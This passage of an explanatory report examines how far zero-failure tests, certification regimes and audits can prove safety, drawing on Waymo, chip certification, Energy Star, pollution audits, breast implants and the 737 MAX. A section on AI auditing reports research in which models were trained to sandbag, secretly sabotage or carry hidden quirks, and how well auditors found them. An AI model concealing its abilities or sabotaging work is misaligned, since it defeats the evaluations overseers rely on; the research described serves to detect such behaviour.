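Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons for any *n* above 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 5%.

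If an AI model completes 100,000 independent conversations without a certain kind of failure, the upper bound on the rate of that failure is 3 / 100,000 = 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still produce 3,000 such failures a day.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which would also depend on how likely different rates were before the test. The calculation also assumes that the test detects every failure. If a grader catches only 60% of them, the bound rises to 0.003% / 0.6 = 0.005%.

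Combining several bounds can make the result too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose an evaluator checks the same 100,000 conversations for ten kinds of misbehaviour and finds none. Adding the ten bounds gives 0.03%. But since no conversation contained any of the ten, the rule can be applied to them as a group, and the bound on the share of conversations containing at least one is still 0.003%.

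### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, the death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years.

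The table shows the distances they calculated for three questions. Injuries and crashes happen far more often than deaths, so measuring their rates takes far fewer miles.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
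| A rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles are a minimum because a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. A fleet with half the human death rate would have at least one death in 275 million miles 78% of the time, so a regulator who insisted on a clean record would usually reject it.

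Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended supplementing test drives with simulations and other methods, running pilot schemes, and writing rules that regulators can revise as evidence comes in.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but it does not answer the question about deaths, because the calculation also requires that there were none. Waymo does not publish deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over the same distance, and a number that small can double or fall to zero by chance.

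The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it estimates a reduction of 95%, or about three instead of 58. These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so others can check the results.

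The crash comparison covers only ordinary streets because Waymo had driven too few miles on freeways. Its robotaxi service on Californian freeways began only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

| 2026 | What happened on freeways |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
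| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| June | Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway rides on 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 |
| 6 November | A car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides in every city |

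The details of the spring incidents come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. It attributes the failures to software that did not recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The autumn dates come from Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the recent encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

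### How a good average hides an untested situation

These incidents do not contradict the 82%, for two reasons. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything adds nothing to the crash count, even if it frightens the workers. Rare situations also hardly affect an average. If one mile in 100,000 ran through a freeway closure, 271 million miles would include only about 2,700 such miles. Even if every one had gone well, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about one per 900 miles of closure.

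A bigger random sample can make this problem harder to see. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that must fail in fewer than 5% of cases. It fails in 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of its use, and in 2% of all others, so its overall failure rate is 2.13%. The system passes a random test of 400 cases 85% of the time. It passes a test of 1,600 cases almost every time, because its overall failure rate is below the limit.

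To have an 80% chance of confirming that a sound system meets the limit for that group, an auditor needs 312 cases from the group. Because the group is rare, random sampling would take about 31,200 cases to yield that many. An auditor who can choose cases directly needs only the 312, a hundredth as many.

Similarly, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must give the state's motor vehicle department evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo could not provide this evidence by driving another 100 million miles on city streets.

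### Eighty evaluations that missed the same flaw

Waymo's incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. The cars run the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too. Their results are not independent, so the rule of three overstates what a clean run by many similar cars proves.

The same problem affects AI tests. Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 scenarios and has a program produce 100 versions of each. If all the versions of a scenario pass or fail together, the 100,000 conversations are worth only 1,000 independent ones, and the upper bound is 0.3% instead of 0.003%. If they agree only partly, a common approximation is

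effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of versions per scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 100,000 conversations count as about 9,200.

Assessors can also lack independence from one another. Common Criteria is an international system for evaluating security products, such as the chips in bank cards and passports. In September 2024 the researcher Thomas Roche disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in Infineon's security chips that lets someone with physical access and expensive equipment work out a secret key from tiny differences in calculation time. By Roche's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

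If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, all 80 would miss it with probability 0.95^80 ≈ 1.7%. A likelier explanation is that the evaluations shared a weakness, such as a common list of attacks or results reused from an earlier evaluation. Suppose an investigator initially gives only a 5% chance to a shared weakness that would make every evaluation miss the flaw. After 80 misses, that chance rises to

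0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.017) ≈ 76%

This depends heavily on the assumed 5% detection rate. If each evaluation had only a 1% chance of finding the flaw, all 80 would miss it 45% of the time, even without a shared weakness. There is also a selection effect, because people hear about the flaws that escaped and rarely about those that laboratories caught before certification. If there had been 60 such flaws, each with a 5% chance of detection per evaluation, we would expect one to survive all 80 evaluations by chance.

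The certifiers' public statements don't settle the question. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with corrected software and said it was still analysing other products. Its comments in that article covered the repairs, not why laboratories had missed the flaw.

In *Does product certification really work?*, Labelle and Leroy (2021) describe the system at the French certifier ANSSI, where they worked. The certifier reviews each laboratory's work to make sure it has tried every possible path of attack. European laboratories and certifiers have also worked hard to agree on how to interpret the criteria. This makes certificates more comparable, but also makes an attack missing from one laboratory's list more likely to be missing from all of them. A regime could require some laboratories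 to use different methods so that its eightieth evaluation shows more than its second did.

### Why airliners are reliable when the calculations cannot prove it

Aviation depends on much stronger reliability claims than anyone makes for a chatbot. The FAA expects each safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion flight hours between failures. Downer points out in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that a single specimen would have to run for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate this.

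Engineers therefore test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole system. If a component has a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance that two independent copies both fail is one in 100 million. Downer objects that copies can fail for the same reason. The geese that hit Flight 1549, for example, damaged both engines within moments. If just 1% of a component's failures also disable the other copy, the chance of losing both is about one in a million, or 100 times the calculated figure.

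Tests of individual parts have a similar weakness because, as with the bird-strike tests, nobody can be sure which differences from real flights matter. Some scholars reply that this is only a philosophical worry, since most engineered products work most of the time. Downer accepts that for ordinary engineering. But a claim of one failure in a billion hours leaves almost no room for error in the tests behind it, so he thinks such calculations cannot work in principle for a new aircraft.

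Yet airliners have turned out about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer argues that this is because the predictions really rest on the records of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs slowly. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Thousands of similar aircraft then fly almost constantly, which reveals failures that no test predicted. Investigators trace the causes and engineers correct the design. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, for example, investigators found that stress at the corners of openings in the cabin had cracked the metal, a problem that pressure tests had missed.

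Downer uses Concorde as an example of an aircraft that lacked this history. It had a new wing shape, new materials and an unusually high cruising altitude, and only 14 aircraft entered service. They made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash is too few to support such a precise comparison, but the earlier crash-free record was also weak evidence of reliability. Even 50,000 flights without a fatal crash would have ruled out only fatal crash rates above about one in 17,000 flights.

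Downer's account also explains why nuclear reactors are harder to judge: there are too few of them, and their designs vary too much, to build up a comparable record. By contrast, a popular chatbot accumulates an enormous amount of use in a week, but its developer may replace the model within months. OpenAI essentially used the method Downer describes when it made a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, and the forecast was least accurate where behaviour had changed a lot.

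### What an update does to a pass

A pass applies only to the software version that was tested. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions, and the company explains that separating them by version would leave too little data for each. At an assumed five million miles a week, a new version would need more than a year to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have updated it long before then. A fix also needs its own evidence. In November, about four months after Waymo finished installing the June update to its freeway software, its cars entered another construction zone.

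Under deVadoss's proposed scheme, a certificate for an AI system would state a maximum failure rate, a confidence level, the mix of situations it covers and an expiry date. It would apply to one exact configuration, including the model version, prompts, tools and memory, and any change would void it. The auditor would secretly choose cases from real traffic so that the system could not recognise the test. With a maximum failure rate of 5% and a confidence level of 97.5%, for example, a system would pass a test of 400 cases if it failed no more than 11 of them.

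The proposal contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which it says requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification and attaches no error rate to the result. The contrast is fair on error rates but overstated on expiry, because Article 44 limits certificates from notified bodies to four or five years, depending on the type of system. The criticism does hold for providers that assess themselves, since they get no such certificate.

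Voiding a certificate after every change could also make products less safe. Labelle and Leroy report that a Common Criteria evaluation takes six to 18 months, and that a maker who corrects a certified product usually has to repeat most of it. Makers therefore have little reason to fix certified products, and some stay on the market with known weaknesses while uncertified competitors are up to date. They expected new European rules to help by withdrawing certificates from vulnerable products and recertifying corrected ones faster.

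Frequent retesting also causes a statistical problem, because each test has a small chance of passing a bad version and those chances add up over many updates. deVadoss simulated 24 successive versions, most of them acceptable and the rest failing exactly at the limit, to compare three ways of handling this problem.

| Rule for retesting | Acceptable versions certified | Chance of at least one wrong certificate |
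|---|---|---|
| Use the same standard of proof every time | 94% | 23% |
| Halve the permitted error each time | 21% | 1% |
| Spend from an error budget that each pass partly refills | 92% | 34% |

Halving the permitted error nearly eliminates wrong certificates but soon makes it impossible for good versions to pass. The refillable budget guarantees a limit on the proportion of certificates that are wrong, even if many more versions are bad. deVadoss says this proportion is arguably what a regulator cares about, but treats the choice between the rules as a policy judgement. In this simulation, the simple rule did slightly better on both measures. The simulation used invented failure rates and no real AI system, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show which rule would work best in practice.

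### Paying for a larger sample

Strict tests also reject good products. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that an AI model fails in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. It can require a short test with no failures or a longer one that allows a few. In every row of the table below, a model whose failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 passes only 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that a model with half the permitted rate passes |
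|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% |

The extra conversations make the test less likely to fail good models, but no stricter on bad ones. Whether they are worth the money depends on what is lost when a good product fails the test. For a driverless car that would prevent deaths, the loss could be large. For a toy bear that tells stories, the loss is mostly the maker's money, so a short, harsh test may be good enough.

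The work a larger sample requires depends mainly on who checks the answers. At five minutes each, people would need about 2,500 hours to read 30,000 conversations and 14,000 hours to read 169,600. An AI grader would save most of that time but can raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, it will flag about 170 in the largest test, and even a perfect model will fail unless somebody reviews those flags. The review takes only about 14 hours, so it makes sense to let the grader search and have people confirm what it finds.

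Reviewing the flagged conversations does not reveal failures the grader missed. People could look for those by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations. But if they read 3,000 and found no failures, then by the rule of three the rate of missed failures could still be as high as one in 1,000. That is ten times the permitted rate and would mean about 170 missed failures in the whole test.

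## Testing the assessors with fake and faulty submissions

Accreditation bodies check whether a laboratory has suitable staff, equipment and procedures. A more direct check is to give the assessor something whose true condition someone else knows or can find out, and compare the verdict with that condition.

| Method | Weakness it can expose | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the product in a shop and repeat the test | The maker sent a better specimen than it sells, or the certificate is false | Hazards that the test does not cover |
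| Apply for a certificate for an invented product | Nobody checks what applicants claim | Whether a laboratory would measure a real product correctly |
| Recheck an auditor's readings | The auditor measured badly or made the numbers up | Errors that both measurements share |
| Submit an item with a seeded fault, which is a defect put there on purpose | The test, or the person running it, misses that kind of fault | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |

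### Crashing child car seats a second time

Authorities in eight EU countries selected nine models of child car seat already on sale and had them retested. Each seat went through a frontal impact at 50 kilometres per hour, a rear impact at 30 and a side impact at 24. The European Commission's *EU testing of child car seats reveals multiple failures* (2026) reports that seven of the nine failed the crash tests, mainly because parts such as headrests broke or the seat did not protect the child's head, neck and chest well enough. Six failed other requirements, such as those on warnings, corrosion and the stated height range. Only one seat met all the requirements tested.

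Seats like these need approval under the same United Nations regulation before they go on sale, so most of them should have passed. Seven of the nine failed, perhaps because the factory changed a material after approval, the maker sent an unusually good specimen, or the first laboratory was lenient. If the authorities kept the approved specimen and crashed an identical one next to the shop-bought seat, they could tell whether production had changed. Nine seats are too few to estimate how many on the market would fail, because seven failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 40% to 97%.

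Repeating a test can expose cheating and poor production, but it cannot reveal a fault that the test does not check for. For example, some child car seats rotate so that a parent can lift the child in from the side. The European Commission warns that current rules include no specific test of the rotating mechanism or its locks. A seat whose lock works loose after a year of use would probably pass when new, both at approval and when an authority retests it.

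The seats were one of 16 product categories in a joint EU project that collected 427 products and tested 407, according to the European Commission. Such testing is a sensible use of money where makers might cut corners.

For AI, the closest equivalent to buying from a shop is testing the version that the public gets. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and it came second. When LMArena added the version that people could download, that version came 32nd. The second test revealed the difference between the submitted and released versions, but it could not show whether users' votes are a good measure of quality.

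### Certificates for products that did not exist

Energy Star is the American government's label for energy-efficient products. In 2009 and 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tried to get the label dishonestly. Its report, *Energy Star Program* (2010), describes how investigators invented four manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logos before any of their products were certified. The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products with made-up figures that met the requirements.

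| Evidence the programme required | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The maker's own figures (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 2 | 3 |

One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system handled the application, and officials said that probably nobody had read the description. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. When it queried a dehumidifier's remarkable efficiency, it accepted an email that repeated the figure.

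Independent verification worked when officials contacted the verifier. They rejected a fan because it was missing from a trade association's register, and a light bulb because it had no certification from a designated laboratory. But they approved a room air cleaner, which the invented maker's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The investigators had left the laboratory's file number blank, and officials accepted their word that the air cleaner met the safety standard.

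The two agencies that ran Energy Star agreed that it relied mostly on self-certification, but said that other checks came after sale, including laboratory tests, inspections of labels in shops, and tests by competitors of one another's products. Complaints from competitors had, for example, led to action over the energy use of LG refrigerators. GAO did not test these later checks, so its investigation cannot show that they failed. But checks after sale come too late for customers who have already paid, and officials acknowledged that they tested only high-volume products at that stage.

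The 15 certificates show that the programme could not stop manufacturers who were trying to cheat. They do not mean that three-quarters of Energy Star labels were false, because most manufacturers were presumably not trying to cheat.

By 10 April 2010 the agencies had ended automatic approvals and begun to require staff review and independent laboratory reports for every product, according to Wendt (2010), in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*. These checks should keep out fake products such as the petrol-powered alarm clock. They do less about another problem in the GAO report, that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy test results, much as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

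### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Rechecking an auditor's work can show whether the auditor reports accurately. The New York State Comptroller did this with New York City's review of bias audits. The strongest evidence on this method comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories must commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

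Factories chose and paid their own auditors, although the other safeguards looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the samples they reported.

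The trial covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The 240 control factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Outside experts repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits, usually within about a week, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate earned 35,000.

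The clearest sign of false reporting was how many readings fell just under the legal limit. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that were between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| The factory | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

The gap between auditors and recheckers fell from 54 percentage points to 25, so the reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not eliminate it. Duflo and colleagues also measured emissions about six months after the last audit and found lower pollutant concentrations at factories whose auditors had been independent. The average reduction was about 0.2 standard deviations, according to the version of the study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

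A separate part of the experiment increased government inspections from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited more factories for violations, but preliminary results showed no significant drop in pollution. The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so it can't show which of these changes to the auditors' incentives mattered most. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in its own audit rules in 2015.

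The rechecks had the same limit as the second round of car seat tests. If a factory released a poison that was not on the auditors' list, the people repeating the measurements would miss it too.

AI companies that signed the White House accord will also choose their own auditors. The Gujarat results don't prove that those auditors will slant their reports in the companies' favor, since a large audit firm has more reputation to lose than a small one in Surat. But randomly rechecking one audit in five would test inexpensively whether they do.

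### The gel that nobody tested

The problem in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, was missing checks rather than false readings. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, examined the design file and audited the quality management system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected the business records or had a finished implant tested.

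PIP's design file described an approved medical silicone gel, but the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors. By the time the French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A British expert group later found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands.

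The audit missed the swapped gel because it only checked the documents against the rules and the procedures against the documents. An implant with the wrong gel could pass as long as the paperwork described the right one. A chemist could have exposed the fraud by comparing one finished implant with the approved material, and an accountant could have exposed it by checking invoices. For example, a hypothetical factory that sells 100,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each needs 30,000 kilograms of gel. If it bought only 8,000 kilograms from the approved supplier, the auditor should ask where the other 22,000 came from.

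Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland because PIP was insolvent. In February 2017, the EU's highest court ruled in her case that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017); Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). However, if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take steps to make sure the manufacturer followed the law. An assessor without such evidence could therefore do everything the rules generally required and still miss the gel.

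The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left to national law whether patients could claim damages from them, according to Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017). Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable to other women in 2021.

In 2013, before the ruling, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit device makers unannounced at least once every three years and check recently made products. The recommendation was not binding, and Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the 2017 judgment left it unclear whether such visits were necessary. A new medical device regulation, adopted two months after the judgment, made them compulsory at least once every five years. It requires the notified body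 to test a sample of devices or a sample from the production process. For the highest-risk devices, auditors must also check that the amount of approved material matches the amount in finished products.

Testing the product and counting the material probably matter more than making the visit a surprise. An auditor who arrives unannounced but reads the same files could still miss the gel, unless it was in plain view.

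### Measuring what an assessor misses

Covert applications and rechecks can expose a weak regime, but they rarely reveal a test's sensitivity, because nobody knows how many faulty products it has passed. Seeded faults solve this because the regulator knows in advance how many products are faulty. For example, it could send a laboratory 20 toy bears, ten of them with weakened stitching around the eyes. If the laboratory finds eight of the ten, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, although with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Even if it finds all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such bears, because a laboratory with that miss rate would find all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

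The ten sound bears are just as necessary, because without them a laboratory that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Secrecy also matters, because staff who know they are being tested may take more care. Some airports keep their tests secret by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary bags, so that screeners never know which threats are real.

Software engineers have used seeded faults since the 1970s to estimate how many natural ones remain:

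natural faults in total ≈ natural faults found × seeded faults planted / seeded faults found

If testers find 15 of 20 seeded faults and nine natural ones, the estimated total of natural faults is 9 × 20 / 15 = 12, so about three are left. This assumes both kinds are equally likely to be found. If natural faults are only half as likely, the testers have found about 37.5% of them, so the estimated total is 9 / 0.375 = 24 and about 15 are left.

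A seeded fault can also expose a blind spot directly, if someone thinks to plant that kind of fault. A cooperative factory could put the wrong gel in a batch of implants shortly before an audit. Chip certifiers could have planted a timing leak in a test chip instead of running an eightieth evaluation that checked for the same things as the others.

### Planted flaws in AI models

AI researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model, then ask people or software agents to find it without telling them what it is. In one such exercise in 2025, three of four teams found the flaw. Repeating the exercise with people is difficult because those who have learned the flaw can't be tested on it again, so Anthropic also built an automated agent to look for flaws. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

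*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Sandbagging means that a model conceals its abilities, which would make a dangerous model look harmless in an evaluation. One team prepared two models that underperformed and three that did not. A second team of three or four people, who did not know which were which, had 160 person-hours to classify them.

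The assessors classified one of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. They suspected all three sound models and wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two flawed ones. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They identified Cedar as flawed and cleared one sound model, but they were no longer confident that the other flawed model was sandbagging, so they classified two of the five correctly.

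The most effective method in the second phase was to train a model on a single correct answer to an evaluation question. This restored the full performance of both flawed models on the tasks where they had underperformed. But it sometimes also improved the sound models, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try the method on every model and task. Taylor and colleagues think doing so would have corrected some of the mistakes, but they did that analysis after they knew the answers.

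Anthropic had much better results with an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at the company, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A human auditor then reviewed the agent's reports and some of the conversations, and within two hours classified all five models correctly, a result that guessing would produce one time in 32.

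The agent's summary flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. Reading the highest-scoring conversations was enough to recover it. Even the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. With a cleaner comparison, the agent would have found all three by itself.

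Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested automated auditing on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for one country's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each time made ten guesses about what had been planted. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

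| Exercise | Models or behaviours | Investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 planted behaviours | Automated agent | 7 found |
| Taylor and colleagues | 2 flawed and 3 sound models | Three or four people | 1 of 5 classified correctly, then 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 flawed and 2 sound models | One person with an automated agent | 5 of 5 classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 flawed models | Automated agent | Success in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, 58.0% with the best added tool |

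The rates are not comparable, because the flaws differed in difficulty and the exercises counted success differently. AuditBench had no models without flaws, so it could not measure false alarms. An agent that listed ten common flaws every time would sometimes be right by luck, and a developer who acted on all ten guesses would waste a lot of time.

Giving the agent more tools did not always help. Some tools distracted it with false leads, and in other cases it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. A tool that looks good in a demonstration therefore needs to be tested again with whoever will use it.

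### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

AuditBench built groups of models in different ways, with the same 14 behaviours in each group. The average success rate of auditing ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor's score therefore depends heavily on the method used to plant the flaw, and natural flaws arise through a different process.

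Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues examined this more closely in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). A model with a planted flaw is usually called a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study. The researchers built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks by examining the models' internal activity.

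The most realistic of the seven methods mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training. One detection technique identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in models built this way. If natural flaws resemble quirks introduced this way, the success rates from most existing exercises are overestimates. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and a liking for pasta is very different from sabotage. The researchers recommend testing each technique on models built in several ways.

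Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) checked 80 models from an existing collection and found that their general chat quality had dropped to 85.7% of the original model's. In one example, a damaged model could no longer explain its decisions, which gave an auditor less evidence. When the researchers rebuilt the models more carefully, one technique for reading internal activity tended to improve most on the models whose general ability had recovered most. Damage can therefore make a planted flaw harder to find than a natural one, though training that leaves obvious traces can make it easier to find.

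The bias could go either way for sandbagging too. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons its way to underperforming might reveal this in its written reasoning, which their trained models did not do. It might instead adapt to whatever the auditors tried.

Auditors who miss a planted flaw have no good basis for saying that a model is free of similar ones. Finding the flaw supports a narrower claim. Anthropic's exercise is decent evidence that its auditors would catch a model that sabotages openly, but very weak evidence that they would catch one that disguises its sabotage as honest mistakes.

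There is a little evidence on whether audits can find behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that an automated agent rediscovered traits the company had already described in Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state into which some conversations drifted. Developers could build on this by keeping old versions of models with natural flaws and giving them to new auditors. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research would have been a good test if auditors had received the model before OpenAI published the problem. Such a collection would be more realistic than planted flaws, but it would contain only flaws that somebody had already found.

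## Using accidents, injuries and recalls to find missed failures

When a certified product injures someone, an investigator can check the certification by working backwards from the injury. Suppose a child chokes on the eye of a toy bear that passed its pull test. The investigator works out how the eye came off, finds the test that should have caught the problem and asks why the bear passed. If other bears from the same batch pass the pull test again, the test may miss this kind of failure, and more bears on sale may have the same fault.

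Unlike a seeded fault, an accident can reveal a failure nobody had thought of. But hindsight makes the missing test look more obvious than it was, so a fair investigator also asks what the assessors knew at the time.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing another 157.

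Both aircraft had a new software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and this angle rose too far, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Each aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor read far too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should not have activated.

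*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, traces MCAS's reliance on one sensor to a classification in Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". That rating allowed a failure probability of up to one in 100,000 and did not require a detailed analysis of how a single fault could cause it. A "hazardous" rating, the next category up, would have lowered the limit to one in ten million, which generally takes two sensors.

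KNKT estimated from only one failure that the MAX's sensors failed about once per million hours. Boeing had a longer record from other 737s. In more than 240 million flight hours, Boeing counted 25 activations of the stall warning, mostly caused by sensor failures, or about one every ten million hours. That rate is close to the limit for a hazardous failure, so it might not have ruled out relying on a single sensor on its own. But the record showed that sensors did fail, and KNKT concluded that Boeing should have assessed how such failures would affect MCAS.

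### Why the simulator tests were reassuring

Boeing had tested unwanted activations with pilots in a simulator. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, explains that the engineers moved the simulated stabiliser directly instead of feeding in a false sensor reading. The pilots saw the nose drop and the trim wheel turn and felt the controls get heavier. They did not experience the other effects of a bad sensor, which include the control column shaking violently to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots on the real flights had to deal with all of these effects at once.

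Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would react within three seconds and then use the trim switches to remove the extra force on the controls. The pilots on the Lion Air accident flight usually pulled back on the column within two or three seconds, but they did not consistently remove the force, and they never worked out that they should switch off the electric trim. A different crew, who had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before, did work this out, but it took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations.

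| What Boeing relied on | What happened in flight | Test that could have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
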